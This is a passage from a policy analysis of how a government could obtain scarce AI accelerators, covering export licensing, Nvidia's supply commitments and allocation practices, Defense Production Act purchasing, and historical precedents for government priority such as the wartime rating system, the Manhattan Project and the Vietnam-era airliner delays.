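The document that finally removed the quotas also added new controls, which took effect on 19 November 2026. They affect allocation mainly by favoring American companies that operate abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists five more countries to which exports of advanced chips now need a license: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. If a Malaysian cloud company loses a shipment because of the rule, Microsoft could buy the same chips and install them in Malaysia. This would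 put more chips under American control without increasing the number in the United States.

The rule also closes a gap that had let Chinese companies rent computing power from chips they could not import. Commerce had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A seller now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. That is the computing power of about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards.

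Existing data centers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license if they want to keep serving those customers. If some of them lose Chinese tenants, accelerators that already have power and cooling will become available to rent, possibly within months. A private lab could rent them, but a state-backed project might be more reluctant, because it would be training a sensitive model in a foreign building that had recently served Chinese companies.

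The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to prevent circumvention of existing restrictions. It does not mention supply for American buyers.

### How many chips these rules could free

Current sales of data center chips to China are small. Nvidia's chief financial officer said that H200s for Chinese customers brought in less than 1 percent of the company's data center revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Data center revenue that quarter was $89 billion, so the Chinese sales came to less than $890 million, or fewer than 30,000 H200s if each sold for $30,000. That estimate is consistent with the same report's statement that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. The report adds that the United States had approved up to 100,000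 for each Chinese company but that only small batches had got through.

The cap would allow far more, about 900,000 H200-class chips according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), a blog post by a data center contractor. That number implies American deliveries of about 1.8 million, which Nvidia has not confirmed. The table compares these quantities with the earlier estimate that Nvidia makes five to six million accelerators a year.

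| Sales that the government could refuse | Accelerators | Share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|
| H200s to China at the mid-2026 pace, for a year | Under 120,000 | About 2% |
| Full approved orders for ByteDance and Tencent | 200,000 | 3–4% |
| H200s to China up to Introl's estimate of the cap | 900,000 | 15–18% |

These percentages overstate the gain in computing power, since an H200 has less than half the processing power of a Blackwell GPU. A Blackwell also needs two large processor dies where an H200 needs one, so if Nvidia canceled 120,000 H200s and used the capacity for Blackwells, it would have enough dies for about 60,000. The last row is mostly hypothetical, because a government cannot free chips that nobody has bought. Secwatch.observer reported that in November, Nvidia assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

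Sales to the five newly restricted countries may be larger, but no public figure separates sales that would need a license from sales to exempt American companies. One hint is the reported $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a cloud company with Chinese links that operates in Southeast Asia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If an accelerator and its surrounding equipment cost $40,000 to $70,000, those deals would cover roughly 170,000 to 300,000 accelerators, presumably over several years. Some of these accelerators may have ended up in China.

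A domestic-first rule aimed at China would free perhaps 60,000 modern accelerators a year at the present pace. Even if the project got every one, that is fewer than the 100,000 in the examples above. To free several hundred thousand, the government would probably also have to refuse chips to friendly countries, including South Korea and Japan, whose factories and goodwill it needs.

### Is there a shortage to solve?

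Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, arguing that American customers were not short of chips. It told National Review that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist", according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Nvidia also said that selling the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China, did not affect its ability to supply other products. Howell makes the same case in a commentary for CSIS, quoting Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years.

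There was evidence for this view at the time. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), a commentary from another Washington think tank, cites two calls with investors in October 2025. Amazon's chief executive said the bottleneck was perhaps power, though it might later move to chips. Microsoft's chief financial officer said the company had been short of space or power, not chips, for several years. The technology analyst Paul Triolo argued that long waits were normal for anyone ordering advanced GPUs.

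The evidence now points against Kratsios's forecast, which held for about a year. Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026) noted that Nvidia itself was warning investors of shortages by August 2026, and TSMC's checks on its customers' data centers suggest that power is no longer the main limit.

But a general shortage doesn't prove that each sale to China delays an American order. Selling H20s or H200s that Nvidia already had in a warehouse would take very little from other buyers, since few American labs want them. Making new chips, however, uses wafers, memory and packaging that are all scarce. Gregory Allen, who also works at CSIS, told Transformer that every chip Nvidia would have sold to China without export controls would have come at the expense of customers elsewhere. He seems to be right about new chips, though how much of the loss fell on American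 buyers would depend on who was next in Nvidia's queue.

The labs that stood to gain said little publicly. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backed the bill, told Transformer that AI companies were afraid to annoy Nvidia because "They can move you to the back of the line." MacKenzie offered no example. If MacKenzie is right, Nvidia can already decide which buyers get chips first, and a legal right of first refusal would weaken that power only for chips Nvidia wanted to sell to a covered country.

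### Lost markets and lower prices

The White House objected mainly because of competition with China. Sacks warned that Chinese companies were quickly reducing their dependence on American chips, and that if American companies could not sell widely, Huawei would take their customers. This argument doesn't depend on whether chips are scarce, because a Chinese developer who learns to use Huawei's chips this year may stay with them after the shortage ends.

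In the short run, though, Nvidia has lost little by selling almost nothing to Chinese data centers, because other customers have bought what it could make. These sales also depend on whether China accepts the chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that on the day Commerce relaxed the H200 rules, Bloomberg reported a remark by Sacks that China was "rejecting" the chip. If China turns the chips down, loosening the American rules will not win back the market, and tightening them will free few chips for domestic buyers.

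Brookings raised more specific objections to the right of first refusal. A foreign buyer who spends weeks negotiating a deal, knowing that an American company can take it at the last minute, will offer less or go elsewhere. The public notice would also show rival chipmakers what Nvidia was charging. Both effects seem likely, but while demand is this strong they would hardly reduce Nvidia's total revenue, because the bill applied only to countries that now buy very little from the company.

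Supporters answered that the bill was not an export ban and that Nvidia could still sell abroad any chips Americans did not want. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025 because American customers are waiting for most of what Nvidia makes. A strict reading of the no-backlog test would leave almost nothing to export, and a lenient one would change little.

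## Buying a place in the queue at Nvidia and TSMC

A government can also get chips the way companies do, by ordering early and committing money. This requires no legal power over the seller and no help from a foreign ministry. But other buyers have been reserving output for years. Anthropic, a private lab, has promised to spend almost 30 times the Pentagon's fiscal year 2027 request for all its Defense Production Act programs.

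### How sellers divide scarce output

Nvidia decides who gets its new accelerators in private negotiations; there is no public exchange or auction for them. Negotiations usually start with a customer's forecast of how many accelerators it will need. Nvidia uses the combined forecasts to order wafers, memory and packaging, often more than a year before it ships anything. The customer places its purchase order later. Nvidia has warned investors in its annual reports that many customers can cancel, change or delay such orders at short notice and without penalty.

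A forecast costs the customer almost nothing, so sellers look for firmer evidence of demand before they spend money to meet it. Some ask for a prepayment, and others want a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for an agreed quantity even if it no longer wants the goods. Customers have paid TSMC to reserve capacity, according to its accounts.

Cash deposits can be small even when a supplier has sold out. Micron held $146 million in customer prepayments in late November 2025, about 1 percent of its revenue for that quarter. By December it had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. A government offering cash in January 2026 would have had to wait for 2027 output or persuade another customer to give up some of its supply.

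Contracts still leave the seller considerable discretion. That December, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the company could meet only half to two-thirds of demand from several key customers, so Micron had to decide who would get less than they wanted. At Nvidia, Jensen Huang told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips "fairly", which he did not define, and to avoid sending them to data centers that were not ready. Later that year, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told analysts that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for GPUs over dinner. Both could pay, so Nvidia evidently did not allocate chips on ability to pay alone.

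SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, advised companies in August 2026 to seek multi-year allocation commitments, contracts that specify a quantity, and an agreed fallback, such as Blackwell chips if Vera Rubin is late. A government would need the same terms. If its contract promised only "reasonable efforts" to deliver, Nvidia could serve a larger customer first without breaching it.

### Nvidia's own reservations

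Nvidia's supply commitments have grown much faster than its sales. Fortune (2026) reported the first large jump, in the quarter that ended in January 2026. The table compares commitments at the end of each of four quarters with that quarter's revenue.

| Quarter ended | Supply commitments | Revenue | Commitments as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
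| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $68.1 billion | 1.4 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

Even these multiples understate how far ahead Nvidia has bought, because they compare commitments, which are costs, with revenue, which includes a large profit. Going by the margins in Nvidia's November results, the goods it sold in the October quarter cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, the $390 billion in commitments would cover more than three years, or a little under two at the sales Nvidia forecasts for fiscal year 2028.

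Most of Nvidia's supply commitments are for memory. They came mainly from long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* (정, 2026), a Korean news agency report from August. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts the memory commitments at $160 billion, which was 57 percent of that month's $279 billion total.

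Nvidia pays little of this in advance. In October 2025 it had prepaid $3.5 billion to suppliers, or 7 percent of what it had promised them. Suppliers build anyway because they expect Nvidia to honor the contract. A new government project would have no record of honoring contracts, and a legislature could cancel it after the next election, so a memory maker might reasonably want more cash up front.

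### Customers that Nvidia helps to pay

Nvidia has been giving customers more time to pay, though in a simple seller's market it could demand cash before delivery. The average time it waited for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, and customers owed it $63 billion, according to Tunguz (2026), a venture investor's blog. Tunguz linked the change to the smaller cloud companies and startups that accounted for much of Nvidia's growth. Nvidia also owned $101 billion of equity in companies that buy its chips.

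Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs. In StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the August earnings call, Colette Kress explained that the labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. Six investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, had agreed to set up financing platforms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors.

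Nvidia also supports the clouds by promising to pay for part of a new data center's capacity whether or not anyone rents it, which makes banks more willing to lend for construction. In return, Nvidia receives a share of the rental income above that guaranteed minimum.

OpenAI's planned campus at Portsmouth, Ohio, shows how much such help can be worth. Nvidia secured the land, power and building space, and OpenAI will use 4.25 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment there. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* puts Nvidia's credit support at up to $105 billion. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November. About $150 billion of that was therefore for something other than supply.

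A state-backed project would compete for chips with companies that Nvidia partly owns and whose debts it partly guarantees. Nvidia would lose money if OpenAI could not fill its campus. But a rich government doesn't need a loan from its supplier, and Nvidia has good reason to want customers other than hyperscalers, several of which design their own chips. Kress described Nvidia as "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud" (neoclouds are smaller clouds that specialize in AI). Nvidia's investments give reason to doubt that it is fully neutral, but they don't show that it has placed a government behind a lab in the queue.

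### Why one contract may not be enough

A contract with Nvidia gives a government access to the memory, wafers and packaging that Nvidia has already reserved. That would be enough for an order of 10,000 or 20,000 accelerators, which Nvidia could fill from its existing supply, as it does for any midsize cloud company.

To supply several hundred thousand chips, Nvidia would have to divert deliveries from other customers or obtain more parts. By the time Vera Rubin went into production in August 2026, every major hyperscaler had ordered it, so a large share of the early output was already committed. Without a priority rating on the government's order, Nvidia would also have no legal protection if it broke those customers' contracts. It would probably offer the government a later delivery date.

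To get additional accelerators, the government would have to add to supply at each step, starting with whichever part takes longest to secure. For 200,000 extra accelerators in the first half of 2028, each with eight stacks of HBM, it would have to reserve 1.6 million stacks before the memory makers sold out their output for that year. It would also need new packaging lines, and substrates from a supplier such as Kinsus, whose expansion should still be under way at that point. If any one supplier refused, the other parts would be useless.

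Private buyers already deal directly with Nvidia's suppliers. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, with projected demand of up to 900,000 wafers a month of DRAM, the type of memory used to make HBM. The letters were not firm orders, but they gave both companies an estimate of demand to plan for.

A government could do the same and then supply the memory to Nvidia. But each generation of accelerator needs its own version of HBM, so if the project switched generations or its design slipped by a year, the government would own a stock of memory that fitted the wrong chip. Having Nvidia buy the memory would be safer, under a contract that required separate, additional reservations and let the government inspect them. Without these terms, Nvidia could relabel supply it already had.

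A deal with a different chip designer would depend even more on these reservations. AMD and Google have their own supply contracts, but a startup without a supply of memory could not deliver much, no matter how good its design was or how much a government paid it.

### Purchases under Title III

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government reorder the queue, and Section 303, in Title III, lets the president arrange purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies that build up American industry. A purchase commitment is the closest thing in the act to a private capacity reservation. It is a promise to buy future output, which a company can show its bank when it borrows to build a factory. The government may pay in advance, and the agreement can last up to ten years. The government can also install equipment in privately owned plants.

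Before using section 303, the president must personally determine that:

- the item is essential to the national defense;
- American industry could not reasonably be expected to provide it in time without the president's action;
- Title III is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

Agencies must notify Congress of the industrial shortfall they want to correct. If their actions to correct one shortfall total more than $50 million, Congress must also authorize them by law. That would stop almost any serious purchase of AI chips, but the president can waive most of these conditions during a national emergency, or after determining that a shortfall would severely impair national defense. The Congressional Research Service found that presidents use the waiver with some regularity. Biden used it in February 2023, and Trump used it for each of a series of energy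 programs in April 2026.

Dodge argued that a president could use Title III to buy GPUs for a public cloud and waive the $50 million limit. The act also exempts these purchases from most procurement rules, which would save months. But it restricts them to "domestic sources", which for a critical technology item means companies that do substantially all of the required work in the United States or Canada, with some allowance for Britain and Australia. Nvidia's accelerators would probably not qualify, since most of the manufacturing happens in Asia. Buying finished computers would also add little to the industrial capacity that Section 303 is meant to build.

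Title III seems better suited to the missing parts of the American supply chain. In March 2023 President Biden used it for printed circuit boards and advanced packaging, and the Pentagon later gave Calumet Electronics, a Michigan manufacturer, $39.9 million to expand. A similar award could buy machines for Amkor's Arizona plant in exchange for some of the plant's future output. Without a rating under Title I, though, the government would get only the priority it wrote into the contract.

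The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with MP Materials, an American mining company, shows how far such contracts can go. The Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred stock under section 303, which made it the company's largest shareholder. It also guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's rare earths and promised to ensure buyers for all the magnets produced at a new factory over ten years. A similar deal for memory could give Micron a reason to build a production line that commercial customers alone would not support, though the line would take years to produce anything.

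H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the act, would remove the need for an act of Congress above the threshold, but agencies would have to notify Congress when spending passed $100 million. The bill would also abolish the waiver, so officials would have to make the findings every time. For a multibillion-dollar purchase, this would be easier than getting a law passed but harder than the current practice of waiving the rules.

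### What the money would buy

The Defense Production Act Fund, which pays for Title III, may carry no more than $750 million from one fiscal year to the next, not counting money that Congress appropriated that year or money that agencies have already committed in contracts. Any excess returns to the Treasury. The cap doesn't limit spending, but it makes it hard to save up for a large order. H.R. 7688 would raise the cap to $2 billion.

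The table converts several sums into Vera Rubin accelerators at about $113,000 each, the same price as in the earlier estimate of $11 billion for 100,000. This price includes the surrounding equipment but not buildings, electricity or staff.

| Sum | Accelerators it could buy |
|---|---|
| Section 303 threshold, $50 million | 440 |
| Fund carryover cap, $750 million | 6,600 |
| Cap proposed in H.R. 7688, $2 billion | 18,000 |
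| Pentagon's fiscal 2027 DPA request, $30.4 billion | 270,000 |

The largest items in the Pentagon's $30.4 billion request include $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. The request was not made to buy AI chips, and even if the other $11.6 billion all went to accelerators, it would buy only about 100,000. Congress may also appropriate less than the Pentagon requested.

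The administration is directing recent Defense Production Act money to energy projects. The 2025 budget law set aside $1 billion for purchases under the act, available until 30 September 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for coal power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal, up to $50 million for transmission lines and $42 million for a gas pipeline. Congress gave no detailed instructions in the law, so the administration could in principle have chosen chip packaging instead.

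Private commitments are much larger. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about 1,200 times the carryover cap. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's advantage, since its payments will be spread over years and depend on revenue it has not earned yet, while the Pentagon's request covers one year. The United States could afford a larger project, but Congress would have to fund it because the existing DPA money is far too small.

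Budget law also puts a federal agency at a disadvantage. A company can promise to buy chips in 2029 and find the money later, but the Antideficiency Act bars an agency from committing money that Congress has not provided, and Title III gives no exemption. The agency can sign a long contract that depends on future appropriations, but a supplier will value that less than a firm promise. To match a hyperscaler's five-year reservation, an agency might need Congress to appropriate most of the money at the start.

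### What governments have bought so far

The US Energy Department has announced some of the largest purchases by any government. In October 2025 it said that Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago would get Equinox, a machine with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice, with 100,000, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. That month it also announced two AMD machines for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, under a partnership worth about $1 billion in public and private money.

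A month later an executive order created the Genesis Mission, a program to connect the national laboratories' computers, data and AI models for scientific research. The order required the department to identify computing resources it could use, including machines available from industry partners. It did not require Nvidia or anyone else to fill the department's orders first.

Under South Korea's October 2025 agreement, the government would get about 50,000 of the 260,000 GPUs, or roughly a fifth, and three domestic cloud companies would run the first 13,000 of these. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver would get the other 210,000 or so for their own businesses.

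The European Union's AI gigafactories are planned data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Consortia of companies would build and run them with public support, and the EU said it would raise €20 billion for the program. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest from groups that together wanted at least 3 million processors, more than half of Nvidia's annual output by the earlier estimate. Most of these proposals would never have become orders.

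| Project | Accelerators planned | Timing given at announcement | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox, United States | 10,000 | First half of 2026 | Argonne laboratory |
| Solstice, United States | 100,000 | No firm date | Argonne, with industry partners |
| Lux, United States | Not published | Early 2026 | Oak Ridge laboratory, with industry partners |
| Discovery, United States | Not published | Delivery in 2028 | Oak Ridge laboratory |
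| South Korean government | About 50,000 | In stages, to about 2030 | Mainly domestic cloud companies |
| EU gigafactories | About 100,000 each | Depends on the site | Mostly private consortia |

None of these announcements included a promise that Nvidia or AMD would serve the government first, and as far as outsiders can tell, the governments waited in the same queue as other customers. Supercomputers for the American nuclear weapons program may be exceptions, because the NNSA puts priority ratings on many of its orders, but it doesn't publish which supercomputer orders were rated.

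The governments also didn't need much priority. Solstice is the largest single machine in the table, and its 100,000 GPUs are about 2 percent of what Nvidia now makes in a year. Governments can also offer sellers things that private customers can't. Kress pointed out that a country can give land and power directly to a regional cloud company, and a site that is ready to switch on may get chips sooner than a larger order for a site that isn't ready.

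The arrangements at Argonne and Oak Ridge also blur the difference between a public and a private buyer. The companies put in some of their own capital and were to share the computing power with the government. If a frontier lab became such a partner, one order would count toward both the state's project and the lab's own supply.

### Is a government just another customer?

When Amazon ordered 2 million GPUs, some other companies had to wait longer for theirs, but few people thought those companies had been wronged. A government that pays the market price and accepts the delivery date it is offered affects other buyers in much the same way. Nvidia can refuse the order, and losing bidders can raise their offers. The government also has to convince taxpayers that the chips are worth the money. Given how much Nvidia has invested in its private customers, a government could even argue that it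 is at a disadvantage.

The objection that a state could outbid private labs is weak so far, because the hyperscalers together plan to spend more in a year than any government has proposed for AI. It would be stronger against a project with hundreds of billions of dollars. A government doesn't need a return, whereas a lab can bid only what it expects to earn back or can persuade investors to risk. A government might pay 50 percent over the usual price, or about $28 billion extra, to get 500,000 accelerators quickly, and consider that cheap compared with a submarine program. Private labs would then have to wait or match a price that made no commercial sense.

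The more serious objection is that the US government has influence over the seller. It decides where Nvidia may export, taxes some of its sales, and can put priority ratings on orders. Since August 2025 it has also owned about a tenth of Intel, a possible supplier of packaging. When an official asks for an early delivery date, Nvidia's managers will consider the government's power over the company as well as the price, even if the official never mentions an export license. The reported Pentagon discussions about Nvidia's board will have made them more careful.

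Under European competition law, officials decide whether a public body's deal gives a company an unfair advantage by asking whether a private operator in a similar position would have accepted the same terms. A useful equivalent here is to ask whether Nvidia would have given the same price and delivery date to a private customer with an equally large order, an equal deposit and a data center just as ready. The announced purchases would probably pass this test, but an order for a million accelerators that skipped a year-long queue without paying a premium would not.

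Outsiders cannot currently apply this test because Nvidia does not publish its delivery schedule or what each customer pays. The government could publish details of its own purchases, including the order date, price, any deposit and delivery dates, while leaving out anything that would reveal a military site.

Some companies will have chips on order before their buildings have power, and the government could also offer to buy their delivery slots directly, with Nvidia's consent. The project would get its accelerators sooner, and each company that gave up a place would be paid a price it had agreed to. If the project instead offered Nvidia a premium, Nvidia would keep the money and the customers whose orders were delayed would get nothing.

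## What happened to other buyers when governments took priority before

In past shortages, governments have mostly put their own orders first and left other buyers to wait. The best-documented cases are American, and they include rationing and informal pressure as well as ordinary priority ratings on orders. Paying private customers to give up their delivery slots would be unusual.

### How top ratings lost their value

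In June 1940, with war under way in Europe, Congress allowed the president to put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones. Because steel, copper and aluminum were soon scarce, officials rated each contract by importance so manufacturers would know which to fill first. The ratings ran from A-1, the highest, to C-10, with ten grades for each letter.

*The Paradox of Planning*, a study of wartime controls by the economists Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), describes how this system broke down. Officials who rated a contract below A-1 could expect the blame if it finished late, so they tended to give A-1 to everything. Contractors could rate their own orders to suppliers, and they did the same. Suppose a mill could make 100 tons of copper a month and had A-1 orders for 150. It would turn away every lower-rated customer and still leave a third of the A-1 metal undelivered, and the ratings would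 not help it decide which A-1 orders to fill.

In November 1941 officials split the A-1 rating into ten grades, and later they added higher ratings, up to AAA. This helped only until too many contracts had the new top ratings. President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942. The Board first tried to decide how much of each material on a long list every manufacturer could buy, but it had too few staff to do this well.

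Civilian buyers waited longest. The US War Production Board stopped passenger car production in February 1942, and carmakers did not start again until the summer of 1945.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

In November 1942 the Board announced a simpler system, which rationed the metal itself. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum, and worked in four steps:

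1. Each government agency that needed metal estimated how much it would use.
2. The Board compared the estimates with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their suppliers. An allotment number went with every order, like a ration ticket.
4. The mills filled orders that had a number and reported their shipments to the Board.

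Cheating was punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. Companies that sold common parts to many customers got their allotments directly from the Board. One claimant agency represented civilian needs, so civilians got a small share of the metal. The plan took full effect on 1 July 1943. By then fourteen agencies were receiving metal every quarter, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated methods distribution materials and fabricated parts* (1943).

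Under the plan, for example, agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel for the last quarter of 1943, when the Board expected the mills to make about 15.4 million. The agencies had padded their requests because they knew cuts were coming, much as TSMC's customers are tempted to do today. The Board allotted 16.9 million tons, still more than the expected supply, apparently to keep the mills working at full capacity.

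American munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, at constant prices, and most historians credit much of the increase to the plan. Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree because the monthly figures don't fit that explanation. Munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Copper production peaked the month before, and aluminum production three months after. The agencies also left about 7 percent of their carbon steel unassigned in the third quarter of 1943, which they probably wouldn't have done if steel had still been desperately short. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that output grew mainly because factories begun earlier were completed.

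Their argument about timing is convincing, although the plan may have helped a little before it took effect, because agencies had known since November 1942 that they would have to keep within an allotment. The ratings and the plan determined who got metal while the new plants were being built, but added little to the supply.

### How the Manhattan Project got its AAA rating

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was among the most important and most secret programs of the war. After the war, the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the project, completed an unusually detailed history of the project's dealings with the rating system. The project needed huge amounts of steel, copper, machine tools, valves and electrical equipment, and other war programs needed nearly all of the same things.

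In July 1942 the Manhattan Project received a rating of AA-3, the same as ordinary war construction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for urgent programs such as landing craft, aircraft and synthetic rubber. The modest rating helped to hide the project's importance, but it did not always secure supplies. Early in 1943 the project wanted $5 million of equipment from General Electric and found that about 80 percent of the company's orders already had an AA-1 rating.

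General Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942. In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he recalled drafting a letter that gave the project the authority it wanted and taking it to Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, to sign. Nelson refused. Groves told him he would have to advise the president to abandon the project because the Board would not cooperate, and Nelson signed.

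From 26 September the District could assign AAA, the highest priority rating, to any item it could not otherwise get in time. The Board normally demanded a detailed justification for each AAA rating. Because the District could not explain what the goods were for, its liaison officer in Washington approved the ratings alone and reported each one within 24 hours. No other program had this power. James Conant, the chemist who advised the project, later called the AAA rating one of the project's turning points, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant’s Interview*.

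The District used AAA for only a small part of its purchases. By March 1946 it had issued a little over $77 million in AAA ratings, about 4 percent of the project's roughly $2 billion cost. But few other programs used AAA much either. Between October 1944 and February 1945 the District accounted for $9 million of the $22 million in AAA ratings, compared with $5 million for the rest of the Army and $8 million for everyone else.

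### What the bomb cost other programs

Nobody seems to have added up the delays. The District admitted that its late, urgent orders disrupted production at various plants and delayed other important programs, and that the Board and the Army's supply command complained constantly. It partly blamed its own staff and contractors. Scientists and contractors placed countless orders at the last minute because they knew that their work was the country's most urgent job and that someone would find them whatever they asked for.

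The District's account of individual factories gives a better sense of the cost:

- At Duriron, a valve maker in Ohio, the project reserved about 95 percent of the capacity for machining alloy steel in the summer of 1944. Officials had to settle conflicts with programs for aviation fuel, ammunition chemicals and tire cord.
- At Thordarson, a maker of transformers in Chicago, the project controlled almost the entire production schedule for about a year.
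- At Allis-Chalmers in Milwaukee, a government order moved about 300 machinists from the company's main plant to work on the project's blowers, which were running late.

The project's own orders also competed with one another at Thordarson. More than 100 of them had an AAA rating, and each contractor told the factory that its job was the most important in the war. The rating no longer distinguished one order from another, so the District itself had to work out a schedule for the plant.

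Moving orders around also reduced output, since a factory loses time whenever it interrupts one job to start another. From February 1943 the Board therefore froze the schedules of factories that made certain critical items, and a high rating alone could not change them. To change one, the District needed a directive, a written order from the Board to a particular company. It obtained thousands of directives and benefited from them more than any other program.

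The District did try to take less from others. It needed copper for the giant electromagnets that separated uranium, but found that taking so much would seriously interfere with artillery shell production, so it borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury instead. It also got about 4,000 of its roughly 9,000 machine tools secondhand. In early 1944 the laboratory at Los Alamos wanted 70 tools that manufacturers could not deliver for four to six months. The District found them at an aircraft plant on Long Island that was losing its contracts, and stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from taking them first.

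The project also added to supply in a few industries by buying equipment and recruiting workers for makers of valves, vacuum tubes and scientific glassware, which helped other war agencies too. The District wrote this history itself and had good reason to present itself as considerate, but its use of silver and secondhand tools did leave more supplies for other buyers.

### Airliners during the Vietnam War

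During the Vietnam War, airlines waited for jets while suppliers built parts for the military. *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), a federal appeals court opinion from the Fifth Circuit in a dispute over late deliveries, describes these delays and the aircraft industry's shortage of engines, landing gear and skilled workers from 1966.

From the Korean War on, airliners had the same DO rating as military aircraft, which gave their makers access to scarce materials. In late 1965 the Defense Department asked to end that rating for airliners. Airlines and manufacturers objected, and the department agreed to keep the rating if the industry would informally put military orders first. In July 1966 the head of the White House's emergency planning office endorsed the arrangement in a letter that soon became public. Officials warned individual companies that they would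 receive a formal directive if they resisted a polite request.

A private order with a government rating still lost its place to military orders. Pratt & Whitney, the only engine supplier to the planemaker Douglas, accepted this partly to keep the rating on its commercial orders. The president of Menasco, which made landing gear, testified that serving Douglas first would have been better for business, but that military orders came before commercial ones.

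Eastern Air Lines had ordered 99 jets from Douglas for about half a billion dollars. Ninety of them arrived late, by an average of 80 days, and the last came in January 1969. It is impossible to tell how much of the delay was due to military priority. Eastern blamed poor management, and Douglas was so short of cash in 1966 that it had to merge with McDonnell the next year. The evidence about supply is thin too. One expert testified that the economy was close to full employment and had no spare capacity to meet military needs on top of civilian ones. If so, speeding up engines for fighters usually delayed engines for airliners.

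#### Who paid for the delay

Eastern sued and at first won. The trial judge told the jury that only formal written orders could excuse Douglas, and the jury excused none of the delay. The judgment came to about $24.6 million, or 5 percent of the price of the jets. Eastern's expert put its lost profits at $23.4 million, while Douglas's expert thought the airline had saved money by getting the planes late.

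The appeals court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. It held that the manufacturer owed nothing for delays caused by the informal policy, both because Eastern's contracts excused delays due to "governmental priorities" and because the DPA's liability shield covered informal requests as well as formal orders. The contracts excused such delays even if they were foreseeable. A private lab whose contract has a similar clause would bear the same risk, even if everyone in the industry had expected the government to step in.

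The court also held that a jury should decide whether Eastern had properly told Douglas that it considered the contracts broken. Eastern had complained often, but it had also told its shareholders that the war was to blame and kept ordering planes from Douglas. A lab that stayed on good terms with Nvidia in the hope of better treatment later could have the same difficulty showing that it had given proper notice.

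The ruling would be less useful to a supplier that had acted on a private phone call. The Vietnam policy was public, the whole industry had accepted it, and the officials behind it had the power to issue binding orders. Also, a federal court in California, where Nvidia is based, does not have to follow the Fifth Circuit's ruling.

### Tepezza and the Covid-19 vaccines

In December 2020 the United States used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to speed up the production of Covid-19 vaccines, and patients with thyroid eye disease, a rare condition, lost their only approved treatment, Tepezza. Catalent, a company that puts finished drugs into vials for other drugmakers, filled vials for both Tepezza and a vaccine, and time on its filling lines was scarce. The vaccine was Moderna's, according to S&P Global (2021). Fierce Pharma's *Horizon faces Tepezza disruptions as manufacturer Catalent tapped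 for Warp Speed* places the work at Catalent's plant in Bloomington, Indiana.

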